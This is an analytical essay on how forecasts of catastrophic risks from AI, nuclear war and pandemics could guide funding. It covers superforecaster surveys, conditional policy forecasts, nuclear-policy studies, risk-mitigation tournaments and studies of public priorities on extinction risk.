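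Superforecasters may instead have cared more about extinction than about other catastrophes. Their forecasts imply a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction and a 1.75% chance that it causes a catastrophe with survivors. For nuclear weapons the figures are 0.074% and 3.93%. If money removes the same fraction of either risk, and extinction is *w* times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors, AI deserves priority when

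1.75 + 0.38w > 3.93 + 0.074w

which is true if *w* is more than about seven. Extinction kills ten times as many people as the smallest event that counts as a catastrophe. A superforecaster could therefore put AI first just by counting deaths, provided that the typical catastrophe with survivors kills less than about 14% of humanity. Anyone who also values future generations would reach the same ranking much more easily.

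Concern about extinction should affect all three questions equally, so it doesn't explain by itself why nuclear weapons came first in one of them. The results fit better if forecasters also considered how neglected each risk is. If *w* is around seven, AI and nuclear weapons deserve about equal priority before anyone has spent anything, and a small change of opinion during the tournament could reverse their order. AI is clearly the higher priority once existing spending is taken into account.

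Other explanations are possible. Superforecasters may think AI risk is easier to reduce for reasons unrelated to neglect, for example because a hundred researchers can work on AI safety without first persuading the leaders of nuclear powers. They may also have divided the money by general impression, without consulting their forecasts, and they may have understood the questions differently from one another. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a reader guessed that some people had treated a similar question about marginal resources as a choice of which areas to expand, while others had assumed a fixed total and moved money between areas.

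A group's average spending can also contradict its median forecast even when no individual's answers conflict. Suppose three out of ten forecasters give all their money to reducing risk from AI, and the other seven each give 40% to nuclear risk and 20% to AI risk. On average, AI gets 44% and nuclear weapons get 28%, although seven of the ten put nuclear weapons first. The group's median forecasts could easily show a higher risk from nuclear weapons than from AI.

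To separate these explanations, the organisers would have had to ask each participant how many percentage points a given sum would take off each risk, and how many times worse extinction would be than a catastrophe with survivors. They could then have worked out the division of money that best fit those answers and compared it with the participant's actual choice. To isolate neglect, they would have had to ask about the same sum with and without today's spending.

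### How a conditional policy forecast works

A conditional policy forecast estimates how much a policy would change a risk. The organisers define an outcome that someone could later check and a policy that governments might adopt, and each forecaster gives the probability of the outcome with and without the policy.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports such a study of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000. The median expert put the probability at 0.3%.

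Experts then imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and their median forecast rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also imagined two sets of safeguards. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

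The safeguards therefore remove 0.85 percentage points, or almost nine tenths of the risk that AI had added. Even if the epidemic killed only 100,000 people, this reduction would avert 850 expected deaths in 2028, worth about $6 billion at $7 million each. A government should not simply spend up to that amount. The benefit applies only if AI has this ability, so a government that put the chance of that at 50%, and expected no benefit otherwise, would halve the figure. It would also have to count the loss to people who could no longer use open models. If it wanted to introduce DNA screening alone, it would need a separate forecast, because the 0.4% is for both measures together.

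One condition in the study was also met years earlier than most experts expected. They put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but by April 2025 the institute and the organisation SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model did as well as a top team.

This does not show that the risk immediately rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, because people who expected AI to pass the test in the 2030s may have pictured a system with many other dangerous abilities, which a model that passed in 2025 might lack. Later evidence supports some caution. The organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether access to LLMs improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that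 most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also thought that if a future trial found AI made people five times as successful, an outbreak would be about twice as likely.

Superforecasters predicted the trial's results better than experts in biosecurity or virology did. Trials like this can test one of the steps by which AI might cause an epidemic, and they produce results soon enough to influence the next budget, but they can't validate a forecast of the epidemic itself.

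### Six policies against nuclear war

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked about policies in more detail in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*. They surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters on the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. That threshold is far lower than a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave 5% and the median superforecaster 1%.

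In a second survey a few months later, nearly all of the same people estimated how much particular policies would change that probability. The most popular of the six general policies was a secure network through which the leaders of all nuclear-armed states could talk to one another in a crisis. Under another, each of these states would conduct a "failsafe review" to find ways that false alarms, faulty equipment or human error might lead to a launch. Participants also forecast the chance that governments would decide to adopt each policy within three years, and how much that chance would rise if a nonprofit had $500 million to promote it.

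| Policy | Cut in risk, experts | Cut in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts | Chance with $500 million, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 7% | 20% | 30% |
| All nuclear-armed states ratify the test ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 10% |
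| US president loses sole authority to launch | 10% | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Treaty to stop making material for bombs | 9% | 3% | 5% | 6.5% |

All the figures are medians. If the six policies' effects were independent, the experts' separate estimates would imply a combined reduction in risk of about 65%, but the median expert expected only 50%. Experts seem to think the policies' effects partly overlap, so a funder who added up the separate benefits would count some of the benefit twice. Superforecasters expected a 42% reduction from all six, slightly more than the 36% that their separate estimates imply. They may think some policies make others work better, or the medians of their separate estimates may not combine consistently.

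A funder with $500 million needs to multiply a policy's effect on risk by how much the money would raise its chance of adoption. The median expert thought that the communications network would reduce risk by 0.85 percentage points and that the money would make the network 10 percentage points more likely, which gives an expected reduction of 0.085 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill 10 million people, that would avert 8,500 expected deaths at about $59,000 each. Superforecasters' medians give a reduction of 0.008 percentage points, or about $625,000 per expected death averted.

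Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness. Much of the benefit of preventing nuclear war might come from avoiding wars that kill far more than 10 million people, and their questions did not separate these from smaller wars. If a policy prevents the larger wars as effectively as the smaller ones, the calculation understates its value. But a hotline might prevent a limited war started by mistake and not a deliberate attack on every major city. The cost estimate also excludes what governments would spend on the network.

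The calculation has another weakness, which better data analysis could fix. Multiplying two medians can give a different result from multiplying each expert's answers and then taking the median. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 5%, and their median estimate of the share the network would remove was a quarter. Multiplying these gives a reduction of 1.25 percentage points, but the median of the experts' individual reductions was 0.85. For the test ban treaty, the same multiplication gives 0.5 points, ten times the median reduction of 0.05.

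This can change which policy looks better. Going by the experts' median reductions in percentage points, spending $500 million on the communications network reduces risk slightly more (0.085 points) than spending it on failsafe reviews (0.075 points). But if their median percentage cuts are applied to a 5% risk, failsafe reviews reduce it more (0.15 points, compared with 0.125 for the communications network). An analyst should therefore calculate the result for each person first and then take the median.

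When participants ranked the policies for funding, both groups preferred the network. About 70% of experts put it in their top three of the nine policies each had considered, and 61% put failsafe reviews there. Only 11% chose removing the president's sole authority, although the table suggests that money would do more for that policy than for either treaty. About 8% of experts thought that change would increase the risk, partly because it might slow an American response and make deterrence less credible.

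### Where forecasters agree about policies

The two groups' estimates of the risk of nuclear catastrophe differed by a factor of five, but their estimates of the fraction of that risk a communications network would remove differed by less than a factor of two. They also agreed on the two best policies. The overall risk multiplies the benefit of every nuclear policy by the same amount, so someone choosing among those policies doesn't need to know it. It does matter when comparing nuclear policies with AI policies, and the groups' estimates of how many percentage points of risk the network would remove differed by a factor of eight and a half.

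The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a study of how a nuclear crisis might get worse, reaches a similar view. It found extraordinary uncertainty, which it attributes mainly to real disagreement about the most likely paths of escalation and the effect of the original crisis. It still considers forecasting useful for developing policies to reduce the risk, and discusses efforts to make states less likely to put their nuclear forces on alert.

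Forecasts of particular events can suggest where to look for such policies. In their first survey, Williams and colleagues asked experts how events before 2030 would change the risk of catastrophe. The experts estimated that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, while a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. But the median expert gave the invasion a 25% chance and the fighting only 5%. If these estimates describe the effects of the events themselves, the invasion is the better target because it is so much more likely. Ruling it out would reduce the total risk by about a third, while ruling out the fighting would reduce it by about a tenth.

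These results come mostly from people in universities and think tanks. Few are from Russia, China or the Koreas, whose governments would have to accept many of the policies. The list also favoured policies of restraint, though some experts believe larger arsenals would deter war better. Experts with more years in the field expected less from the policies. They may have learned from failed diplomacy or grown weary, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

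### When a policy is only a sign of safety

A forecaster may expect less danger if governments adopt a policy without thinking that the policy would reduce it. For example, Russia and the United States are more likely to sign an arms control treaty if relations between them improve, and better relations make war less likely with or without a treaty. Suppose the treaty has no effect at all:

| | Relations improve | Relations worsen |
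|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a treaty | 60% | 10% |
| Risk of nuclear war, with or without the treaty | 2% | 8% |

The probability of war is 2.9% if the countries sign a treaty and 6.2% if they don't. Both forecasts are correct, but the treaty itself has no effect on the risk, so a funder who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that it lowers the probability of war by 3.3 percentage points.

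The error can also make a helpful policy look harmful. Governments might regulate AI strictly only after an accident showed it was more dangerous than they had thought. If so, a forecaster would expect more danger in worlds with strict rules than in worlds without them, even if the rules helped.

Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what a policy would cause and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about the world. Participants may not have managed this. It is hard to imagine North Korea joining a communications network of all nuclear-armed states without also imagining a friendlier North Korea. A future study could test the instruction by giving it to a random half of participants. If both halves gave the same answers, either the policy's adoption would reveal little or people were ignoring the instruction. The test would be more informative with a treaty like the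 one in the example, which depends heavily on good relations.

In their 2022 proposal for improving forecasts of existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest asking forecasters what would happen if governments implemented a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This separates the policy's effects from those of the political events that would normally lead to it. It also sets the timing. Otherwise, a forecaster who expects politicians to delay a steep carbon tax until Florida is under water would report almost no benefit, even if the tax would work well when adopted sooner. But governments can't implement a policy immediately, so nobody can ever check the answer.

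### Forecasts that already include the policy

A headline forecast is an average over worlds in which governments adopt a policy and worlds in which they don't. If *q* is the chance of adoption, p₁ is the risk with the policy and p₀ is the risk without it, a consistent forecaster reports

p = q·p₁ + (1 − q)·p₀

as long as adoption is not itself a sign of greater or lesser danger.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI regulation would reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 1%, and that governments are 90% likely to introduce it. The overall forecast is then 1.4%. Without the regulation, the risk would be 3.6 percentage points higher, but an official might conclude from the forecast that no AI policy could be worth more than 1.4 points. If the forecaster thought regulation only 10% likely, the overall forecast would be 4.6%.

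A campaign that made regulation five percentage points more likely would reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points in both cases, even though the headline forecast is more than three times as high in one as in the other. A funder who used headline forecasts to choose between countries or hazards would favour those where people expect governments to do little, whether or not money could change that.

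This matters for XPT because some participants counted on precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of teams' arguments for low AI risk includes the continued growth of AI safety research, successful regulation and a refusal to let AI control critical systems. Others doubted each of these. A low forecast is compatible with a strong case for regulation if the forecaster expects good regulation, but not if they think AI is harmless. XPT's medians combine both kinds of forecast.

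The nuclear study only partly solves this problem, because participants compared each policy with their headline forecast, not with a world without it. The measured effect is therefore the full effect multiplied by 1 − q, where q is the policy's probability. Experts gave the communications network a 15% chance, so its full effect would be about 18% larger than they reported. The AI regulation in the example was 90% likely, so the same method would give a reduction of 0.4 points instead of four.

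### Tournaments for comparing policies

Forecasters asked for careful answers may not give them, so Karger and colleagues proposed "risk-mitigation tournaments", which would apply reciprocal scoring to policies. Two teams would separately estimate how much each policy would change the risk if governments implemented it immediately, write down their reasons and predict the other team's estimates. If the teams ranked the policies in the same order, the organisers could pass the ranking to policymakers. If the rankings differed, the organisers could run another round in which each team predicted how the other had reacted to its arguments.

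The teams would also estimate a policy's effect separately for different futures. Suppose both teams agree that a policy would cut the risk of nuclear war from 4% to 2% if China invaded Taiwan, and from 1% to 0.9% otherwise. A team that put the chance of invasion at 25% would expect the policy to lower the risk by 0.575 percentage points, while a team that put it at 5% would expect 0.195. The teams would know that they disagreed about the chance of an invasion and not about the policy's effect in either case, so a funder could ask China specialists to settle the disagreement.

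Karger and colleagues illustrate the potential benefit with an example in which a pandemic has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. A policy chosen by one trusted expert reduces the risk to 8%, and one chosen through a tournament reduces it to 7.6%. If forecasters also used the proposal's other methods for writing questions, explaining forecasts and spotting early warnings, the risk would fall to 5.7%. The researchers call these effect sizes guesswork, and the example shows only that even a slightly better choice of policy would be valuable when the stakes are this high.

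The proposal's main weakness, acknowledged in the text, is that later events can't expose a misconception about a policy if both teams share it, because nobody will observe the world in which governments acted immediately.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried other parts of the 2022 proposal. XPT combined forecasting with persuasion, and from May 2022 to October 2023 the institute experimented with conditional trees, which break a long-run risk into a sequence of earlier events. The 2024 nuclear study came close to a risk-mitigation tournament. Participants estimated and ranked the effects of policies, and they predicted the median expert's forecast of nuclear catastrophe and of several earlier events. But they did not predict one another's estimates of the policies' effects, so the study did not test the tournament's central idea.

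In the study, people who were better at predicting the experts' forecasts did not differ noticeably from others in how well they thought the policies would work, so their scores were not a clear guide to whether to trust the optimists or the pessimists about policy.

Organisers could partly make up for this by scoring the forecasts they can check. Within a few years they will know which policies governments have adopted, and a funder who wants to finance a campaign needs good forecasts of adoption. Experiments such as Active Site's can test some claims about how a policy or technology works. Only the last step, from those results to the probability of catastrophe, would still depend on forecasters predicting each other.

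### A questionnaire that joins forecast, effect and allocation

A better survey would collect all the quantities from the same person. For a choice between a campaign for a nuclear policy and a campaign for an AI policy, it might ask about each hazard:

1. What is the probability that it will kill more than 10% of people within five years, at any time before 2045?
2. What would the probability be if governments never adopted the policy, but took the other precautions you expect?
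3. What would it be if they adopted the policy next month after drawing lots, so that the decision revealed nothing about how dangerous the world is?
4. How likely are they to adopt it within three years if the campaign gets no new money, $250 million or $500 million?
5. How many people would a catastrophe probably kill, and how many times as bad would extinction be?

The person would then divide $500 million between the campaigns, first with today's spending in place and then in a world where nobody has spent anything on either hazard. Because the sum is the same, any difference between the two answers would measure the effect of neglect. The table shows how one person might answer.

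| | Nuclear policy | AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast as things stand | 4% | 2% |
| Risk without the policy | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| Risk with the policy | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| Chance of adoption with no new money | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of adoption with $500 million | 30% | 50% |
| Risk removed by the $500 million | 0.05 points | 0.1 points |

These answers are consistent because averaging the risks with and without each policy, weighted by its chance of adoption, gives the headline forecasts of 4% and 2%. The nuclear risk is twice as high, but the money would reduce the AI risk by twice as much. If this person gave most of the money to the nuclear campaign, they would need to believe that a nuclear catastrophe would be more than twice as bad as an AI catastrophe, or that the first $250 million would be unusually effective there. Otherwise, the organisers could show them the last row and ask whether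 they wanted to change the division or one of the estimates.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, should divide the money before they answer the other questions. People who have just estimated a policy's effect may feel obliged to make their spending match that estimate, and the organisers would want to know how they would divide the money without that prompt.

Such a survey would be expensive with human participants alone. Testing one policy with three budgets, two wordings and two levels of existing spending takes 12 versions. In the nuclear study, the median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and judged only nine policies. Williams and colleagues paid participants an average of $525 each, or almost $80,000 in total, before prizes and the cost of their own work. Even so, only ten experts answered the questions on policies between China and the United States.

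AI systems could now take over much of this work. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that, on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025. AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). A funder could have AI forecasters answer every version of the questionnaire for hundreds of policies every month, for little more than the cost of the computing.

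The questions in these contests resolved within months, so parity there doesn't show that AI systems can estimate the effect of a treaty on nuclear war in 2045. Agreement among AI systems would also be weak evidence, since a thousand answers from one model may contain little more information than ten. Two teams built from similar models might predict each other almost perfectly because they had learned from the same texts, and reciprocal scoring would reward them for it.

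The cheapest sensible design would probably use AI forecasters to find the few estimates that change where the money goes, and pay human experts to spend their nine hours on those. People should still judge how much worse extinction would be than a catastrophe with survivors, whatever the cost, because the answer depends on what they value.

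## What members of the public choose

Forecasters can estimate what a policy would achieve, but in a democracy voters influence which dangers the government spends money to reduce. Their priorities often seem unrelated to the size of the danger. The United States spends over $100 billion a year fighting terrorism, which kills about as many Americans as lightning and accidents with home appliances. Many researchers assume that voters misjudge how deadly such risks are. Friedman tested that assumption in *Priorities for Preventive Action* by asking 3,000 Americans about 100 risks to life, from heart disease and bicycle accidents to nuclear war.

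People in the survey compared two randomly chosen risks at a time, judging, for example, which killed more Americans last year or which the federal government should spend more on. Each person made 60 comparisons, covering four of nine possible questions. A risk's score on a question is the share of its comparisons in which people chose it. Cancer was chosen in 88% of its comparisons on spending, so it scores 0.88. Comparing pairs stops people from calling everything a top priority, but it shows only how they rank the risks. Someone who thought every risk was a thousand times deadlier than it is could still answer every question about deaths correctly.

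Together, people's answers ranked the risks well by number of deaths. The correlation between the scores for deaths and the actual numbers of deaths, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.82. Individuals were less accurate. The average person picked the deadlier of two risks 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so much of the accuracy comes from combining thousands of answers.

These beliefs had little to do with how people wanted to spend money. They ranked smoking first for deaths but 45th for spending. They ranked terrorism 51st for deaths and 58th for overall harm, but third for spending, after cancer and heart disease. They also ranked terrorism second for unfairness to its victims, after child abuse, and second for the government's responsibility to reduce it, after nuclear war.

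Friedman used a regression to predict each risk's spending score from its scores on harm, unfairness and government responsibility. With the other two scores held constant, a risk that won 20 percentage points more of its comparisons on harm would be predicted to win only about two points more on spending. The predicted difference is eight points for the same increase in unfairness and seven for government responsibility. Harm alone explains about a third of the variation in spending scores, while all three scores together explain 83%. The pattern was similar among Republicans and Democrats, and across education levels.

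Better forecasts may therefore leave public priorities unchanged. People who already know that terrorism kills few Americans but still want to spend heavily on preventing it have no reason to change their minds when they see a more accurate death toll.

### Last year's deaths and next century's

Forecasts of catastrophe are about the future, but the questions about deaths and harm were about last year. Nuclear war killed nobody that year, so people were right to rank it near the bottom for harm. People also answered two questions about the future: which risk could do more harm in a particularly disastrous year, and which was more likely to get worse. The table gives some of the rankings out of 100.

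| Risk | Spending priority | Harm last year | Unfairness to victims | Government responsibility | Harm in a disastrous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 32 | 3 |
| Terrorism | 3 | 58 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Biological terrorism | 14 | 86 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 96 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 88 | 15 | 19 | 22 |
| Climate change | 38 | 79 | 78 | 28 | 61 |
| Artificial intelligence | 88 | 95 | 93 | 69 | 97 |
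| Asteroid collision | 97 | 100 | 94 | 83 | 85 |

People gave higher priority to risks they expected to get worse, but this effect was about half as strong as that of government responsibility. The potential for disaster mattered only in a more detailed analysis that allowed for differences between groups of respondents. A forecast that a danger is growing might therefore influence voters more than a correction to last year's death toll.

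AI came near the bottom on every question in the table except government responsibility. Friedman ran the survey before ChatGPT existed, and respondents thought AI was less capable of causing a disaster than bicycle accidents, so the low priority they gave it doesn't show that they would neglect a danger they believed in.

Forecasts could also affect people's choices by changing what they think the government is responsible for. In a follow-up survey of 500 people, respondents tended to hold the government responsible for risks that affect many citizens or that people can't avoid without public help. Someone who learned that an engineered pandemic could kill a tenth of the population might decide that preventing it was the government's job. This would appear in the regression as an effect of responsibility, even though a belief about the size of the danger had caused it.

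The survey didn't ask people what they thought the money would achieve. Friedman argues that voters' views on cost-effectiveness are practically inseparable from their priorities, because voters want more from public spending than saved lives. But a survey could ask people how many deaths they think an extra $1 billion would prevent. People may have ranked smoking 45th because they doubt that more money would persuade many smokers to quit. Some apparent value judgments could therefore be beliefs about how much spending can reduce a risk, and evidence could change those beliefs.

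### Catastrophes nobody has lived through

Friedman thinks people know roughly what kills Americans because they talk to doctors and notice who around them dies. They can't learn about engineered pandemics or superintelligent machines this way, so their beliefs about catastrophes may be much less accurate.

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimates that 58% of the public would name climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. XPT's superforecasters and experts both thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Part of the difference is that AI doesn't readily come to mind. When YouGov offered people a list of causes in 2023, 17% chose AI. If their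 forecasts are reasonably accurate, forecasters therefore have more to tell the public about extinction than about terrorism.

Accepting those numbers might not change what people want. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. These figures may not mean much, since the college graduates' estimates moved so far when the answer format changed. But the same people also said how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority, and the median answers were 30% in the United States and 40% in China. XPT's experts put the risk at 6%, so most people could accept the expert forecast and still not make preventing extinction the top priority.

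Two experiments suggest that people don't apply such a threshold. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half began by considering a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. This made extinction seem worse by comparison, and their median threshold for it was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the other group. Everyone then rated reducing extinction risk against five other causes, such as healthcare and education, from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favour reducing extinction risk. The average was 0.64 for those who had considered the city and 0.54 for the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

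In the second experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10–15 minute lesson on multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among people who had not taken the lesson. The two groups gave extinction almost the same priority, −0.69 and −0.68. The lesson also taught that unlikely disasters can deserve priority, which may have cancelled out the effect of the lower estimate, so this result doesn't establish that lowering someone's forecast has no effect on their priorities.

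The untreated groups in the two experiments differed by 1.2 points, far more than the effect of either treatment. Both groups answered similar questions in early 2023, but the first group had just read about a risk that would certainly kill everyone if it happened. The surrounding questions may matter more than anything people learn about probability. Neither experiment told participants what forecasters think, so the most direct test would be to show one group a forecast of 1% and another a forecast of 10%, and ask both to divide a budget.

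### How much worse extinction seems than near-extinction

A funder also needs to know how bad people think extinction would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. Anyone who chose the second difference thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity. The table shows how many did so under different descriptions.

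| Description of the outcomes | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants will enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Most people seem to think first of the victims, and 80% of humanity dying means almost as many deaths as extinction. The results for zebras and for sterility support this, since both make it easier to set aside immediate human suffering. Among people who had made reducing existential risk their most important cause, 86% judged the difference between 80% dying and extinction to be the greater one without prompting, though only 28 people in that group answered the question.

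These judgments could decide where money goes. According to the earlier calculation from the superforecasters' forecasts, AI deserves priority over nuclear weapons if extinction is more than about seven times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors. If such a catastrophe typically kills 20% of people, someone who counts only deaths would consider extinction five times as bad, and should put nuclear weapons first. Someone who compares catastrophes with survivors by their deaths, but thinks extinction is more than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity, would consider extinction more than eight times as bad as losing 20%, and should put AI first.

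In the British sample, a short reminder about the long term raised the share from 23% to just over half. Schubert and colleagues doubt that the unprompted answers are people's considered views. This is plausible, because the reminder only pointed out that humanity could have a long future if it survived. Responses to the last description are weaker evidence of those views, because it promised a future without war, crime or sadness, which nobody can guarantee.

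### Support that costs nothing

People readily support preventing catastrophes when the question leaves out what they would have to give up. In one of the American surveys by Coleman and colleagues, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. The median participant thought the world spends 2% of its income on this and should spend 11%. Shulman and Thornley's programme would take a far smaller share of American GDP. But when another American sample ranked eight causes, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

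*Majority public support for government action on catastrophic risks* (Kerr, Boyd and Wilson, 2025) reports similarly broad support in a survey of 1,012 New Zealanders. Two thirds wanted the government to make specific plans for catastrophes such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and 60% wanted a dedicated agency to monitor the risks. Only 8–15% were opposed, and support didn't differ greatly by political orientation. Trust in scientists was the strongest predictor of support. The results suggest a government could write such plans without much controversy, since plans are cheap. They don't show how much New Zealanders would pay to carry the plans out, or what other spending they would cut.

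Asking people about one danger can also reduce their support for dealing with another. In April 2020, for *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 3,203 Americans to answer questions about either the coronavirus pandemic or climate change. At the end, 800 of them chose which of six kinds of government-funded research they supported, three for each threat. Those asked about climate change supported an average of 1.00 of the three kinds of climate research, compared with 0.61 among those asked about the pandemic. Support for pandemic research differed less, averaging 1.72 of the three kinds after the pandemic questions and 1.45 after the climate questions.

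This fits the idea of a "worry budget", in which concern about one threat leaves less for others. But people who supported more pandemic research also tended to support more climate research, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for political orientation. So some people are more willing than others to fund protection of every kind, and a survey's topic shifts everyone's attention. The experiment lasted only for a ten-question survey, so it can't show whether a real pandemic displaces concern about the climate for years, but it gives funders a reason to distrust a poll about a single hazard.

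### An evening at Harvard

People's belief in AI risk and the priority they gave it both rose at a public event in March 2026. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at Harvard before and after a short talk by Soares, a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

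About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 50% to 70%, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Of the 15 people who knew little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

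The audience chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, so their views are a poor guide to anyone else's. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Respondents at Harvard also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers are closer to a baseline risk than to an ordinary forecast. Agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise, and the increase from 93% to 96% amounts to about two people. The audience also heard moral arguments along with reasons to expect disaster, so the higher estimates may not have caused the stronger agreement.

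A deliberative poll would avoid some of these problems. Its organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree, and then survey them again. A control group that answers both surveys without taking part shows how much opinion would have changed anyway. But participants hear forecasts, moral arguments and policy details together, so organisers would have to leave the forecasts out of the briefing for a random half of the groups to measure their effect.

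### Ranking risks after studying them

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more structured procedure, which Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) describe in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*. They explain that earlier ranking exercises described risks inconsistently, and that nobody had checked whether the rankings were valid or reproducible. In the new procedure, researchers first choose the risks and the attributes that matter, such as deaths, injuries, economic damage and uncertainty, then describe every risk in the same terms on a summary sheet. Participants study the sheets and rank the risks overall. They also say how much each attribute matters to them, and researchers use these answers to calculate a second ranking. Participants then discuss the risks in a group and can revise their rankings.

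If the two rankings agree, people's overall impressions probably reflect what they say they care about. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested this with 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to students at an imaginary middle school. The two rankings agreed reasonably well for both individuals and groups. Risk managers are used to this kind of analysis, so the general public might be less consistent.

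In later workshops, members of the public used the method to rank ten homeland security hazards by how much each worried them. Pandemic influenza came first, followed by hurricanes, earthquakes and tornadoes. Terrorist bombings came sixth and cyberattacks last. Friedman's respondents, who had no information to study, put terrorism second of 100 risks for worry and cyberattacks 19th, far above tornadoes (60th), hurricanes (66th) and earthquakes (78th). The workshop participants said they relied more on what they learned there than on what they already knew, and their rankings moved closer to the calculated ones as the sessions went on.

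This is the best evidence here that information about likelihood and consequences can change what worries people. It isn't conclusive, because the participants were not a representative sample and the study had no comparison group that didn't receive the information. The summary sheets may have led people to focus on measurable consequences and think less about whether a death was unfair. Participants disagreed most about terrorist nuclear detonations and industrial chemical accidents, which have severe consequences and uncertain probabilities. Catastrophic risks are similar in both respects, so the method might produce less agreement about them.

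A ranking of worries also leaves out what money would achieve, so it doesn't show how people want to spend it. To learn that, researchers have to ask people to choose between projects with prices.

### Spending €700 million on a river

Participatory value evaluation asks people how they would spend a government budget. *Participatory value evaluation for the evaluation of flood protection schemes* (Mouter, Koster and Dekker, 2021) asked 2,900 Dutch citizens to advise their government on how to spend €700 million. At each of four places along the river Waal, participants could either raise and widen the dikes or choose a scheme, usually more expensive, that also gave the river more room to flood safely. They could spend the remaining money on six other projects, including road improvements and extra flood protection elsewhere, or save it for the next year.

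The budget was fixed in one version of the study, and participants could change it in the other. Each €8 million change raised or lowered tax by €1 per household. Most participants left the budget unchanged. Of those who made their own choices, 122 lowered it and 82 raised it. Participants could also delegate the decision to an expert, and 14% did so with the fixed budget and 21% with the flexible one. Those who delegated received a smaller payment for taking part, so more people might have delegated if the payments had been equal.

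Participants favoured giving the river more room, particularly where this improved nature and recreation. TU Delft's *Long Term Ambition Rivers* reports that they would give up a road project on the A2 motorway to pay for it. This is much more useful to a ministry than a finding that most people support flood protection, because it identifies something they would give up.

The study can't show whether probabilities influence such choices, because both schemes at each place reduced the risk of flooding equally. But the method could easily test this, since Mouter and colleagues already varied the projects' costs and benefits slightly between participants. A version for catastrophic risks could vary the baseline risk and the number of percentage points each project removes. If people spent more on a vaccine programme when it removed 0.2 points than when it removed 0.1, the researchers could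 measure how much weight participants gave to risk reduction and what they would give up for it.

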